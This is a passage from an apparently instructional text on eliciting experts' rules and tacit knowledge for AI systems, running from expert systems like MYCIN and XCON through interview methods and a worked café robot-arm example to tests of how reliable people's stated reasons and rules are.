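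PUFF was a favourable case. Every patient took the same tests, and the engineers could reuse the reasoning program from MYCIN, an earlier system that gave advice on infectious diseases. MYCIN itself took years. Its developers recall in *Knowledge Engineering* that putting specialist knowledge into a program had been an obvious bottleneck since DENDRAL, their first expert system, which worked on problems in chemistry. The hardest part came at the start, when the engineer had to help the expert decide which concepts the field contained and how they were related. Experts had a vocabulary for explaining their work to novices, but it was probably too coarse for expert decisions. After that, the work settled into a cycle:

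1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes them.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that the program still handles them.
4. If an old case goes wrong, the two of them discuss it and return to step 1.
5. The expert tries new cases until one goes wrong.
6. They return to step 1, or stop once a large number of new cases have caused no trouble.

The developers thought this cycle was simple and effective, but so slow that it was one of the main problems in building an expert system. They had assumed experts would write each rule without looking at the others, but some wanted to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to put a number on how certain a conclusion was. They had also assumed experts would not need to know how the program combined its rules, but experts sometimes had to know this to predict what a new rule would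 do.

Maintenance took even more work in the long run. XCON was a program that chose the components for computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The first version DEC received, in 1980, had about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that the program had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or around twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so difficult to change that DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

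Part of the difficulty is that, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems*, programs of this kind often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. The rule "Go round electronics" has the same fault, because it does not include the condition that it lapses when the cup is empty. An engineer who inherits 6,200 such rules has to work out what each one was for before she can safely delete it.

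### Knowledge that people cannot readily state

Feigenbaum thought that much of experts' knowledge stayed private because they were unable to share it, not because they were unwilling. An expert, he wrote, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made this point more generally in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, but usually can't say how.

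*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but cannot readily put into words. Polanyi explains it in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a face relies on the eyes, nose and mouth but attends to the face as a whole. Someone who probes a dark room with a stick relies on the pressure in her palm but attends to what the tip is touching. The details guide her even though she isn't thinking about them, and if she turns her attention to them she may falter, like a pianist who starts thinking about his fingers.

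Some tacit knowledge used to be explicit. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes the "expert blind spot", in which steps that once took conscious reasoning become pattern recognition with experience. A waiter whose first manager told him to serve hot drinks from the side away from children may have forgotten the instruction while still following it, and a good question can help him recall it. But nobody told him how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. He learned that by carrying cups, so an engineer would do better to measure his movements than to ask him.

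Researchers disagree about how much of an expert's knowledge questioning can recover. Feigenbaum was optimistic, provided that a second person carefully analysed the expert's work on many specific problems. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, are more cautious. They accept that experts cannot fully put into words much of what they know, and point out that many different methods could explain any finite set of observed actions. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with rewards.

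### Four ways to ask

In another invented case, a company wants its robot coffee arm to serve customers in a café. One of its engineers sets out to learn how a waiter with fifteen years' experience avoids spills.

She could begin with a *structured interview*. She prepares her questions, asks him to divide the job into stages, and then asks at each stage what can go wrong, how he can tell and what he does about it. Afterwards she turns her notes into draft rules for him to correct. An hour of this covers a lot and teaches her the vocabulary of the job. However, he will tend to describe a typical day, or the procedure he thinks he ought to follow, and he won't mention anything he does without noticing.

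In *thinking aloud*, the waiter says whatever passes through his mind while he carries drinks. The engineer records him and speaks only to remind him to keep talking. She then transcribes the recording and marks each point where he considered more than one option. He has little time to tidy up his reasoning, so she learns the order in which things occur to him. But he doesn't put his automatic steps into words, and he can't easily voice his thoughts while talking to a customer.

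For rare and difficult situations, she could use the *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989. It reconstructs one hard case from the past:

1. The waiter picks an incident in which his experience made a difference.
2. He tells the whole story without interruption.
3. The engineer draws up a timeline with him and marks each point where he could have acted differently.
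4. At each of these points, she asks what he noticed, what he expected to happen and what else he considered.
5. She changes a detail and asks what he would have done then, or where a beginner would have gone wrong.

This is a good way to find warning signs and exceptions, including some that might not come up in a month of watching. But the waiter knows how the incident ended, which may affect what he remembers noticing, and a single incident doesn't show how widely its lesson applies.

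Finally, the engineer could watch him work and *ask questions afterwards*. She films a shift, notes each time he pauses or changes direction, and plays those moments back to him the same day. She will see habits he would never have thought to mention, but not dangers that don't arise during the shift or decisions that leave no trace, such as walking on because everything looked normal.

*Cognitive task analysis* is the general name for methods meant to bring out the thinking behind skilled work, and practitioners often combine several. The website Global Cognition cites a chapter by Richard Clark, of the University of Southern California, and his colleagues, who counted more than 100 types in use. Most of these methods begin with background reading, so that the interviewer doesn't waste the expert's time on what is already in the manual.

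### How much experts leave out

Surgeons teach by describing what they do, so gaps in their descriptions matter. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compares three ways of getting surgeons to explain how to insert a shunt, or tube, into the femoral artery in the thigh. In two, surgeons recalled the procedure unaided, with or without a simulation. The third, cognitive task analysis, produced descriptions that were about 70% more complete.

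If cognitive task analysis found 70% more than the surgeons described unaided, their descriptions contained 1/1.7, or about 59%, of what it found, so they left out about 41%, not 70%. The real gap could be larger, because the interviews may also have missed things. Research in other fields suggests that experts are especially likely to omit their judgements and decisions, which are what someone collecting rules of thumb most needs.

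The way researchers measure omissions can favour cognitive task analysis. In one common design, they film surgeons teaching a procedure, build a "gold standard" list of steps from cognitive task analysis interviews with other surgeons, and count the steps missing from each lesson. If the interviewed surgeons never mention a step, it will not be on the list, so leaving it out of a lesson will not count as an omission. A more complete description may still contain mistakes, and researchers need a separate test of whether people's stated reasons are accurate. The interviews are also slow, so they may not be worthwhile for a procedure whose steps are already well documented.

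### From a hunch to a rule

The rest of the waiter's interview, also invented, shows what can be gained from the extra time. The engineer plays him a recording of the arm carrying an open cup towards a seated customer. "I wouldn't go in there," he says. "I just know it's risky."

The engineer asks him for a time when he had the same feeling and turned out to be right. He remembers stopping short of a table the week before, just before a woman stood up into the space where his tray would have been. They work out that he stopped while the woman was still sitting. When the engineer asks what he saw, he says he saw nothing and just stopped. So she asks what would have had to be different for him to keep walking, and he says he would have gone on if the woman had been settled.

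"Settled" is still vague, so the engineer changes one detail at a time and asks whether he would still have stopped. He says he wouldn't have if the woman had been leaning forward to type, because people do that all day. When the engineer asks about her pulling her feet back under her chair, he thinks about it and says that this was what he saw. People pull their feet back before they stand up. He wouldn't have stopped if she had looked at him, because then she would have waited for him to pass. If the cup had had a lid, he wouldn't have worried at all.

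The engineer writes:

- **Condition:** If the arm is carrying an open cup towards a seated person whose feet are drawn back under the chair, it should stop out of reach until the person stands up or settles.
- **Exception:** It should continue if the person has looked at the cup and stayed seated.
- **Test case:** A man is leaning over his keyboard with his feet stretched out in front of him. The arm should continue.

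She then shows the waiter 20 new recordings. He marks where he would stop in each, and only then does she tell him the rule's answer. His marks differ from the rule's answers on three recordings, all of customers on bar stools, who keep their feet back on a rail the whole time. She limits the rule to ordinary chairs, which is the kind of limit that Bobrow and colleagues found missing from expert systems. She also learns that the arm needs a way to detect feet.

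### Current practice

*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version of this work at Siemens, the German engineering company. Its simulation software helps engineers compare designs for products such as car batteries, but users often needed a specialist's help to plot the results. The researchers interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each, one on the software and one on designing charts. The software expert always begins by checking whether the results have converged, meaning they have stopped changing much, and the researchers wrote this check as code. The chart expert recommended showing no more than two variables on certain plots, with dashed lines for any that had not converged. The researchers put advice like this into a language model's instructions. When the first plots turned out poorly, they collected more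 rules, much as MYCIN's developers had done.

Twelve evaluators rated the finished agent and a language model that could look up manuals and code examples but did not have the experts' rules, scoring their output in five scenarios from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60 and the other system 0.85. In two scenarios, the system without rules plotted 14 variables at once on an axis so long that the plot was useless. The smallest gain was from 1.17 to 2.00, on a plot that the evaluators disagreed about widely.

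The agent had other additions, including a component that sorted users' requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. It is also weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because Ulan uulu and colleagues report that the experts stated clear rules directly. In one scenario, an expert's own plot showed which materials made an unusual design different from the others. The agent could not detect unusual designs, so it had not acquired at least one skill the expert used in practice.

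Zou and Xu designed the BC Protocol to recover the steps that experts skip. An interviewer and an expert discuss one of the expert's decisions aloud, as equals. The edited transcript, which keeps the hesitations and changes of mind, becomes training material for a language model. The interviewer should know enough to follow the expert but not enough to share all of the expert's assumptions, because a complete outsider tends to get a popular lecture and a close colleague may not notice a missing step. For the most demanding questions, the interviewer changes something the expert has taken for granted and asks what would follow, as the engineer did with the customer's feet. The interviewer also decides when to stop, since an expert would stop as soon as the answer felt obvious.

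In the test, Xu gave his judgements on detective and mystery fiction in 20 samples from conversations with Zou and in 20 that he wrote alone on the same topics. Three language models scored each sample from 1 to 5 without being told how it was produced.

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shows natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Leaves no gaps in the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
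| States premises that experts usually take for granted | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Packs in information | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Considers what would follow if things were different | 1.50 | 1.20 |

The large advantage in the first row is unsurprising, because the editing deliberately kept the hesitations that the judges were looking for. The conversations did no better in the third row, which bears most directly on tacit knowledge. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given credit for technical terms that only hint at a premise, or that Xu is unusually explicit when he writes. The differences in the second and fifth rows could be due to chance. Zou and Xu also argue that choosing the right people matters more than refining the procedure, but the experiment couldn't test this because they were the only pair. They also didn't train a model on the samples to see whether it learned more from the conversations.

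Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice starts by studying records of a professional's dealings with other people, without producing anything. It then drafts work that the professional reviews in full. Later it can move on to work that needs only approval, and eventually to acting alone. It stores each correction and retrieves it when a similar case comes up. The professional doesn't have to recall everything in an interview, but the system still has to guess the reasons behind what it observes. Recording a coaching session or a medical consultation also requires a legal basis and respect for the rights of everyone present.

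Weber and Taneja's pilot tested only part of this design. They used an openly available collection of professional material instead of watching someone work, and a language model scored the answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. The average score was 0.717 out of 1 when the system looked up relevant passages, and 0.957 after a structured process turned the material into an account of the professional's method and style. However, the professional helped define the scoring criteria during that process, which may have favoured the second system. Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration and report no significance tests.

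### Choosing when to ask

All these methods depend on an expert's time, so it helps to know which decisions are worth asking about. MYCIN's developers found that working on a specific case was a good way to focus an expert's attention. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) automates the choice of case for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

The agent attempts the same task eight times. SynAct looks for points where different attempts reached the same situation but took different actions, and checks whether those actions led to different final results. It scores each point by the *mutual information* between the action A and the outcome O:

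I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O given A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so the score is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the invented examples below, an agent writes database queries to answer questions about a shop's sales. At each decision, four attempts go one way and four go the other.

| Decision | What happens next | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two tables to open first | All eight attempts end with the same query | 0 bits |
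| Whether to count cancelled orders | Each choice always leads to its own final query | 1 bit |
| Whether to use order dates or delivery dates | Three of the four attempts with order dates end with one query, and three of the four with delivery dates end with another | 0.19 bits |

With SynAct, the first question would be about the cancelled orders. SynAct doesn't need the correct answer, so it can find useful questions even when every attempt fails. A score based on success would then be zero, because all eight attempts would have the same result. But SynAct will miss a mistake that the agent makes every time, because it needs at least two different actions to compare, each taken in at least two attempts. An action that the agent takes a tenth of the time has only a 19% chance of appearing at least twice in eight attempts.

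The expert then receives all the selected decisions together, identifies the recurring mistakes, and writes a *convention* of two to four lines saying what to do. The expert also describes the kind of mistake the convention should prevent, which Liu and colleagues call an *antipattern*. When the agent fails a task, it checks its attempt for the antipattern, and it reads the convention and tries again only if it finds a match. On the database tasks, giving the agent the convention every time turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. No successes were lost when the agent read it only after a failed attempt that matched the antipattern, but this relies on the benchmark to report whether the first attempt succeeded.

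The "expert" in these experiments was Claude Opus, a stronger language model. Liu and colleagues say a human could do the same job, but they did not test whether a person would write the same conventions or how long it would take. The results therefore concern how to use an expert's attention, and don't show that the method can draw out tacit knowledge.

Across four benchmarks and four agent models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round of questions. Liu and colleagues also report a rise of 11.7 points, but that figure uses the best of several rounds in each setting, so some of it may be luck. Both figures include whatever the agents would have gained from a second attempt without any advice. Four other methods had access to the same expert but drew lessons from whole attempts. Even the best of the four in each setting gained an average of 4.4 points.

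The evidence that the scoring helps is mixed. In one comparison, choosing decisions by mutual information raised accuracy by 12.5 points, while choosing them at random raised it by 8.2. But under the final test procedure, the gains after one round were indistinguishable across the ways of choosing. A single convention summarises mistakes that recur across many tasks, so the expert may see enough examples of them whichever decisions the system picks. The scoring was more useful when the expert stayed available to correct individual tasks. In 15 of 16 settings of this kind, the best way to decide which tasks to send to the expert was SynAct or a version that also used its learned convention.

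### Choosing how to ask

A system can also choose the form of its question, as Jeon and colleagues' simulated learner did when it moved from demonstrations to comparisons. If a person's time is limited, the system could choose the kind of question it expects to yield the most information per minute of answering. SynAct's designers fixed its question formats in advance. It asks for a general convention during training and for corrections to single decisions during use.

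Counting information this way can lead a system to undervalue open questions. If the waiter takes ten seconds to say which of two recordings looks safer, half an hour of comparisons could provide up to 180 bits, while the half-hour interview produced one rule. But comparisons can only help a learner choose among explanations it already has. If the arm records the customer's position but not her feet, its best explanation will leave out the cue the waiter uses, however many pairs he judges. Once the engineer has made the arm record her feet, comparisons can quickly settle how far back her feet have to be. If the arm's predictions stop improving despite more comparisons, it may be time for someone to ask the waiter what he is looking at.

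## Measuring how reliable people's rules and reasons are

The waiter in the invented café has told the engineer that the arm should stop if a seated customer has drawn her feet back under her chair. Before the engineer builds in this rule, she should find out whether the waiter gives the same answer when he sees the same recording twice, whether the rule matches the choices he makes, and whether following it prevents spills.

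A good result on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A waiter might stop every time a customer's feet are drawn back, and describe the habit perfectly, in a café where foot position doesn't predict who stands up. An engineer who checked only for consistency would accept this useless rule. Another waiter might hardly ever spill a drink but give a completely wrong account of how he manages it, and an engineer who looked only at how few drinks he spills would trust that account.

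### Giving the same answer twice

Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure because nobody needs to know the right answers. A week later, the engineer shows the waiter some of the recordings again, mirrored so that he is less likely to recognise them, and counts how often his new answers match his old ones.

The count also limits how well any rule can predict him. Suppose he follows a fixed rule but slips at random on a share q of the recordings. He gives the same answer twice if he follows the rule both times or slips both times:

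agreement = (1 − q)² + q²

If he agrees with himself on 82% of the repeats, q is 0.1. Even an exact statement of his rule would then match only 90% of his answers, and the other 10% wouldn't be evidence that the rule was stated wrongly. Real slips probably cluster on borderline cases, so the repeats need to include hard recordings as well as easy ones.

When the answers are ratings, researchers often estimate consistency without repeating items. They fit a formula that predicts the ratings from features of each case, and calculate R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat R² as a measure of how consistently a judge uses the information, and 1 − R² as inconsistency. Unlike repeating items, this method works only if the formula has the right form. For example, a waiter might always stop if the cup is open and the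 customer's feet are back, and never otherwise. If the four combinations of cup and feet are equally common, a formula that can only add the two features together reaches an R² of 0.67, even though he follows his rule every time.

Consistency also depends on the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, 28 Irish general practitioners judged cases of chronic low back pain. The average R² was 0.78 for their ratings of severity and 0.71 for their ratings of the risk of future disability. They also gave more weight to mobility and current pain when rating severity, and more to the patient's motivation when rating future risk. So an engineer who has tested a waiter on "is this table risky now?" has learned little about how he would answer "where will the trouble be in ten minutes?"

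### The case against people's explanations

Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people can describe how they decide. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case that they often can't. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

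People also blamed things that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to how they rated the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows is more useful to someone collecting rules, because the same people gave both accurate and inaccurate reports. Women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five details, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. In the table, 1 means that two sets of answers follow exactly the same pattern, and 0 means that they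 are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, rather than observing what went on in their minds. Their answers are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Both groups did well on the intelligence rating because it is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence. By this account, the waiter's explanation of his work may be what any waiter would have said.

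The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In the application study, each correlation rests on only five details and compares group averages, so it can't show whether some readers knew much better than others what influenced them.

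*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper might be aware of comparing the pairs and finding the last one sheerer without knowing why it seemed sheerer. This may work as a philosophical defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because she needs to know the causes.

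### Better results for everyday preferences

A much larger set of experiments had more favourable results. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, about 240 people each made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The other used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute.

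The researchers then worked out from the choices which weights and shortcuts each person had probably used. The average correlations between reported and fitted weights were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding such people, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the scientists' average guess was 0.44.

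Outsiders did worse this time, even though each one saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing them accurately. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an attentive stranger can't work out. This knowledge could come from introspection, although Morris and colleagues accept that it might also come from memories of earlier choices.

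The results about shortcuts are less encouraging for anyone who wants to learn rules of thumb. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% by chance. Most people could describe fairly well what mattered to them, but not how they had used it to choose.

Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the variation. People who considered themselves introspective or had more experience of choosing homes or films did no better. An engineer therefore can't rely on people's own reports to find a self-aware expert, and has to test the people available.

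Farber (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a student thesis on food. Only 12.9% of 471 participants made choices that implied the same top attributes as the ones they ranked highest. But he inferred the ranking of nine attributes from 27 choices, while Morris and colleagues had 100 choices for the same number of attributes, so some of the mismatch may be measurement noise.

The findings of the stocking and home studies are compatible because the tasks differed. In the home study, people reported only on attributes labelled in a table and shortcuts the researchers had described, and they were told at the start to notice how they chose. The stocking shoppers had no such warning, and they were influenced by something that nobody regards as a reason. People may describe well how they weigh the considerations in front of them but still miss anything else that influences them. For example,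 the waiter can probably say whether he cares more about spills than speed, but he needed help to notice that he watches customers' feet.

### Fitting weights to a person's choices

*Policy capturing* is the standard way to check stated weights against behaviour. As *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes it, people judge a series of made-up situations that differ in several features, and researchers use regression to find which features explain the judgements. For the waiter, the engineer would:

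1. Make a set of imaginary routes, each with a score from 0 to 10 for three features: distance from customers, evenness of the floor, and speed.
2. Vary the scores independently, so that routes far from customers aren't also the slow ones.
3. Ask the waiter to rate each route.
4. Find the weights that make the squared differences between his ratings and the weighted sums as small as possible.
5. Ask him what weights he thinks he uses, and compare.

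In this invented example, route X passes close to customers, has an even floor and is fast, and it scores 4, 8 and 9 on those three features. Route Y keeps further away but is bumpy and slow, and it scores 6, 4 and 3.

| | Distance | Floor | Speed | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Fitted weights | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 5.45 |

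The waiter's own description favours X, but his behaviour favours Y. Both sets of weights put the features in the same order, so asking him to rank them would not have revealed the problem. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized* reports that participants' importance ratings ranked four qualities in the same order as their influence on participants' judgements, but this result is less reassuring because matching ranks can hide different weights.

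The fitted weights may not be the true ones. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such a test compares two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking. Either can be wrong. The regression, like a reward learner with a short list of features, may attribute to distance the effect of something it leaves out, such as quiet. And the waiter may have described how he thinks he should choose, which is worth knowing even if he doesn't choose that way.

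The engineer can test the two sets of weights on routes that she left out of the regression. If the fitted weights predict the waiter's ratings better, they describe him better. She can then show him the fitted weights. Doherty and colleagues report that this kind of feedback is much more effective for learning complicated judgements than telling people how their decisions turned out. The waiter may look at the 0.75 and say that he fusses too much about customers and should have picked X, or that Y is right and he had overrated the floor. The regression doesn't show which answer is right, but it gives him something definite to accept or reject.

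A formula fitted to a person's estimates can be more accurate than the person. In a classroom example from *Guessing means*, a set of course notes, someone estimates five scores from pairs of grades. The estimates are 69, 79, 80, 85 and 87, and the correct scores are 71, 77, 79, 83 and 89. A formula fitted only to the estimates, without the correct scores, gives exactly 71, 77, 79, 83 and 89 once the decimals are dropped. It keeps the person's way of weighing the grades but leaves out their slips. Five tidy cases are weak evidence that this works in general, and it fails if the person's errors are systematic, because the formula then copies them.

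### Checking a rule against what happens

Neither set of weights shows whether X or Y spills less coffee. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* explains that researchers can compare a doctor's weights with the "correct" ones when someone can establish the right answer independently. To test a rule like the one about feet, the engineer needs recordings that show what the customers did next.

Suppose she has 1,000 recordings of the arm passing a seated customer, and in 20 of them the customer stands up. The rule would have stopped the arm in 16 of those 20, and also in 49 of the 980 where the customer stayed seated, so only about a quarter of the 65 stops would have been useful. If a collision with an open cup loses 100 points and a stop loses 1, following the rule loses 65 points for the stops and 400 for the 4 collisions it misses, or 465 in total. Ignoring the rule loses 2,000 points for 20 collisions.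 With a lid on the cup, a collision might lose only 2 points. Following the rule then loses 65 + 4 × 2 = 73 points and ignoring it loses 40, so the waiter was right not to worry about cups with lids.

An expert's own record is often a poor substitute for this test. The laptop's owner has never carried coffee over it, so she can't tell from years without a spill whether her detour was necessary.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

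Often nobody has recorded what happened, or labelling the cases would take an expert weeks. *Data programming*, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues developed and built into software called Snorkel, estimates how accurate rules are without labelled cases. Someone writes each rule as a short program that votes on a case. A computer then runs all the rules on many cases and estimates their accuracy from how often they agree with one another.

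Three yes/no rules are enough to show the idea. Let a be a rule's accuracy, assume it is the same on cases where the answer is yes and cases where it is no, and let c = 2a − 1. A rule that guesses has c = 0, and a perfect one has c = 1. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

a1 a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

which rearranges to

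2 × agreement − 1 = c1 c2

In an invented case, the engineer has three rules for when the arm should stop. Rules 1 and 2 agree on 68% of recordings, and each agrees with rule 3 on 62%. This gives

- c1 c2 = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- c1 c3 = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24
- c2 c3 = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives c1² = 0.36, so c1 = 0.6 and rule 1 is right 80% of the time. Rule 2 has the same accuracy. For rule 3, c3 = 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, so it is right 70% of the time. Changing the sign of every c would fit the numbers equally well, so the engineer also has to assume that her rules are better than guessing.

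She can now turn votes into probabilities. If "stop" and "carry on" are equally likely initially and all three rules vote to stop, the odds that stopping is right are 4 × 4 × 7/3, or about 37 to 1. When rules 1 and 2 disagree, they cancel out, which leaves 70% confidence in rule 3's vote. A learner can train on these probabilities instead of an expert's labels.

All of this depends on the errors being independent, and rules from one café are unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose that rules 1 and 2 both came from the same waiter and share his blind spot about bar stools. Each is right only 70% of the time, but they go wrong together on 14% of recordings, where independent rules would do so on 9%. Rule 3 comes from someone else and is right 80% of the time. The agreement rates are then:

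- Rules 1 and 2 are both right on 54% and both wrong on 14%, so they agree on 68%.
- Rule 3 agrees with each of them on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

These are the same three numbers as before, so the calculation would again give 80%, 80% and 70%, and the engineer would most trust the two worst rules. More recordings wouldn't help, because the agreement rates would stay the same. If all the rules made the same mistake, they would agree with each other and so appear accurate.

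A modest number of cases with known answers can reveal the problem. A rule that is right 70% of the time will usually get between 61 and 79 of 100 such cases right, so 100 is about the fewest that could distinguish it from a rule that is right 80% of the time. Getting rules from people who learned the job in different places also helps.

### When experts disagree

Two waiters who watch the same recordings will give different answers on some of them. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading if one answer is much more common. If both waiters let the arm carry on in 95% of recordings, they would agree on 90.5% even if they chose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

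kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 93% here gives a kappa of only 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The engineer should also check how often each waiter disagrees with himself. If the two waiters disagree with each other no more often than that, slips may explain all of their disagreement.

A real difference between people may be about facts or values, and their answers alone don't show which. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, asked 20 doctors to think aloud while they read about six patients and decided whether to prescribe. A patient's smoking counted in favour of the drug for some doctors and against it for others. One doctor might reason that smokers are at higher risk and need the drug more. Another might want the patient to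 give up smoking first, either because she thinks that would do more good, which is a difference about facts, or because she thinks patients should do their share, which is a difference in values.

To separate them, the engineer can stop a recording and ask both waiters how likely the customer is to stand up, before asking whether they would stop or carry on. If one says 5% and the other 50%, they disagree about a fact, and enough recordings will show who is closer. If both say 10% but one would stop and the other would carry on, they probably differ over how much a spill matters compared with a delay. More recordings can't settle that, but the owner can decide because it is her café.

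Averaging is a reasonable way to deal with slips, which tend to cancel out, but it can be a bad way to deal with differences in values. If one doctor gives smoking a weight of +1 and another gives it −1, the average is 0, and a machine trained on the average would ignore smoking even though both doctors thought it important. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sees the same tension in training language models, where one reward function has to represent the desires of many people. Keeping separate weights for each person, at least until someone has looked at why they differ, keeps the disagreement visible.

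### How the question changes the answer

People's answers sometimes seem inconsistent because of how they were asked. The psychologist Tversky described a large body of evidence that methods that should be equivalent for eliciting a preference give systematically different answers. The waiter may give route X a higher mark out of ten than route Y, yet pick Y when he has to choose between them. A learner that treats both answers as readings of one fixed preference will be wrong about at least one of them.

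The order and appearance of the questions also matter. Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, though the training treats each label as independent, and that the way choices appear on a screen affects which one people prefer. An engineer can check for both effects by shuffling the order for each person and swapping the left and right positions on some of the repeats. She shouldn't rely on people to report a preference for the option on the right, given what happened with the stockings.

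Designers of feedback tools make such decisions all the time, and Shi (2026) says in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that they usually do so as an afterthought. One early interface for comparing pairs of video clips let people answer that the clips were equal or that they couldn't tell. A later one for language models asked people to choose the better of two responses. If an interface has no "can't tell" option, it records a guess the same way as a firm preference.

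InstructGPT, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from rankings of four to nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 9 × 8/2 = 36 comparisons, which saves a lot of time, but the comparisons are not independent. Someone who carelessly puts the best response last gets eight of them wrong. The developers kept all the comparisons from one ranking together in training because they were closely related.

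Newer interfaces give people more help. Shi describes one, DxHF, which uses a language model to split two long answers into separate claims, links claims on the same subject with lines, and fades those rated less relevant. This should make long answers easier to compare, but the person now sees the model's relevance ratings before deciding for herself what is relevant. If she misses a serious error because its text was faded, her choice partly reflects those ratings. Showing some pairs of answers without fading would reveal how often it changes people's choices.

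### A short test for a rule

The engineer can check the waiter's rule in a few sessions. The numbers here are only illustrative.

1. Repeat some items. The waiter watches 120 recordings, each of which pauses before the customer moves, and marks where he would stop. A week later he sees 30 of them again, mirrored and in a different order. For half of the repeats, the question changes from "would you stop?" to "would you carry on?" If he contradicts himself mainly when the wording changes, she should fix the question before she questions the rule.

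2. Hold some cases back. She develops the rule on 80 recordings and uses it to predict his marks on the other 40. She compares it with a formula fitted to his choices and with the lazy prediction that he will always carry on. She also compares the rule with what the customers did next, since a rule can match the waiter and still be wrong about customers. With 40 recordings, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so she should ignore small differences.

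3. Bring in a second expert. A waiter from another café marks the same recordings without seeing the rule, and guesses what the first waiter pays attention to. Nisbett and Wilson recommended a comparison of this kind. If the guess is as accurate as the first waiter's own account, that account may be common knowledge in the trade and not insight into his own decisions. It may still be a good rule. Where the two waiters' marks differ, she asks for their predictions and then their preferences.

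4. Search for exceptions. If 60 randomly chosen recordings contain no exception, the true rate could still be about 5%, so waiting for exceptions to turn up is slow. She asks both waiters to invent situations in which the rule would fail, and looks for recordings with unusual chairs, children or customers in wheelchairs. The bar stools turned up quickly, but a customer who stands up without moving her feet first might not appear in hundreds of recordings. When an exception holds up, she writes it into the rule with the case that revealed it, so that whoever inherits the rule can run the case again.

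## Teaching which features matter

The waiter's rule about feet could pass all of these tests and still be useless to the arm, because the arm's input doesn't include where anyone's feet are. The same problem arises even when nobody states a rule, because a learner that can't measure the real reason for a person's choices will give weight to some other feature instead.

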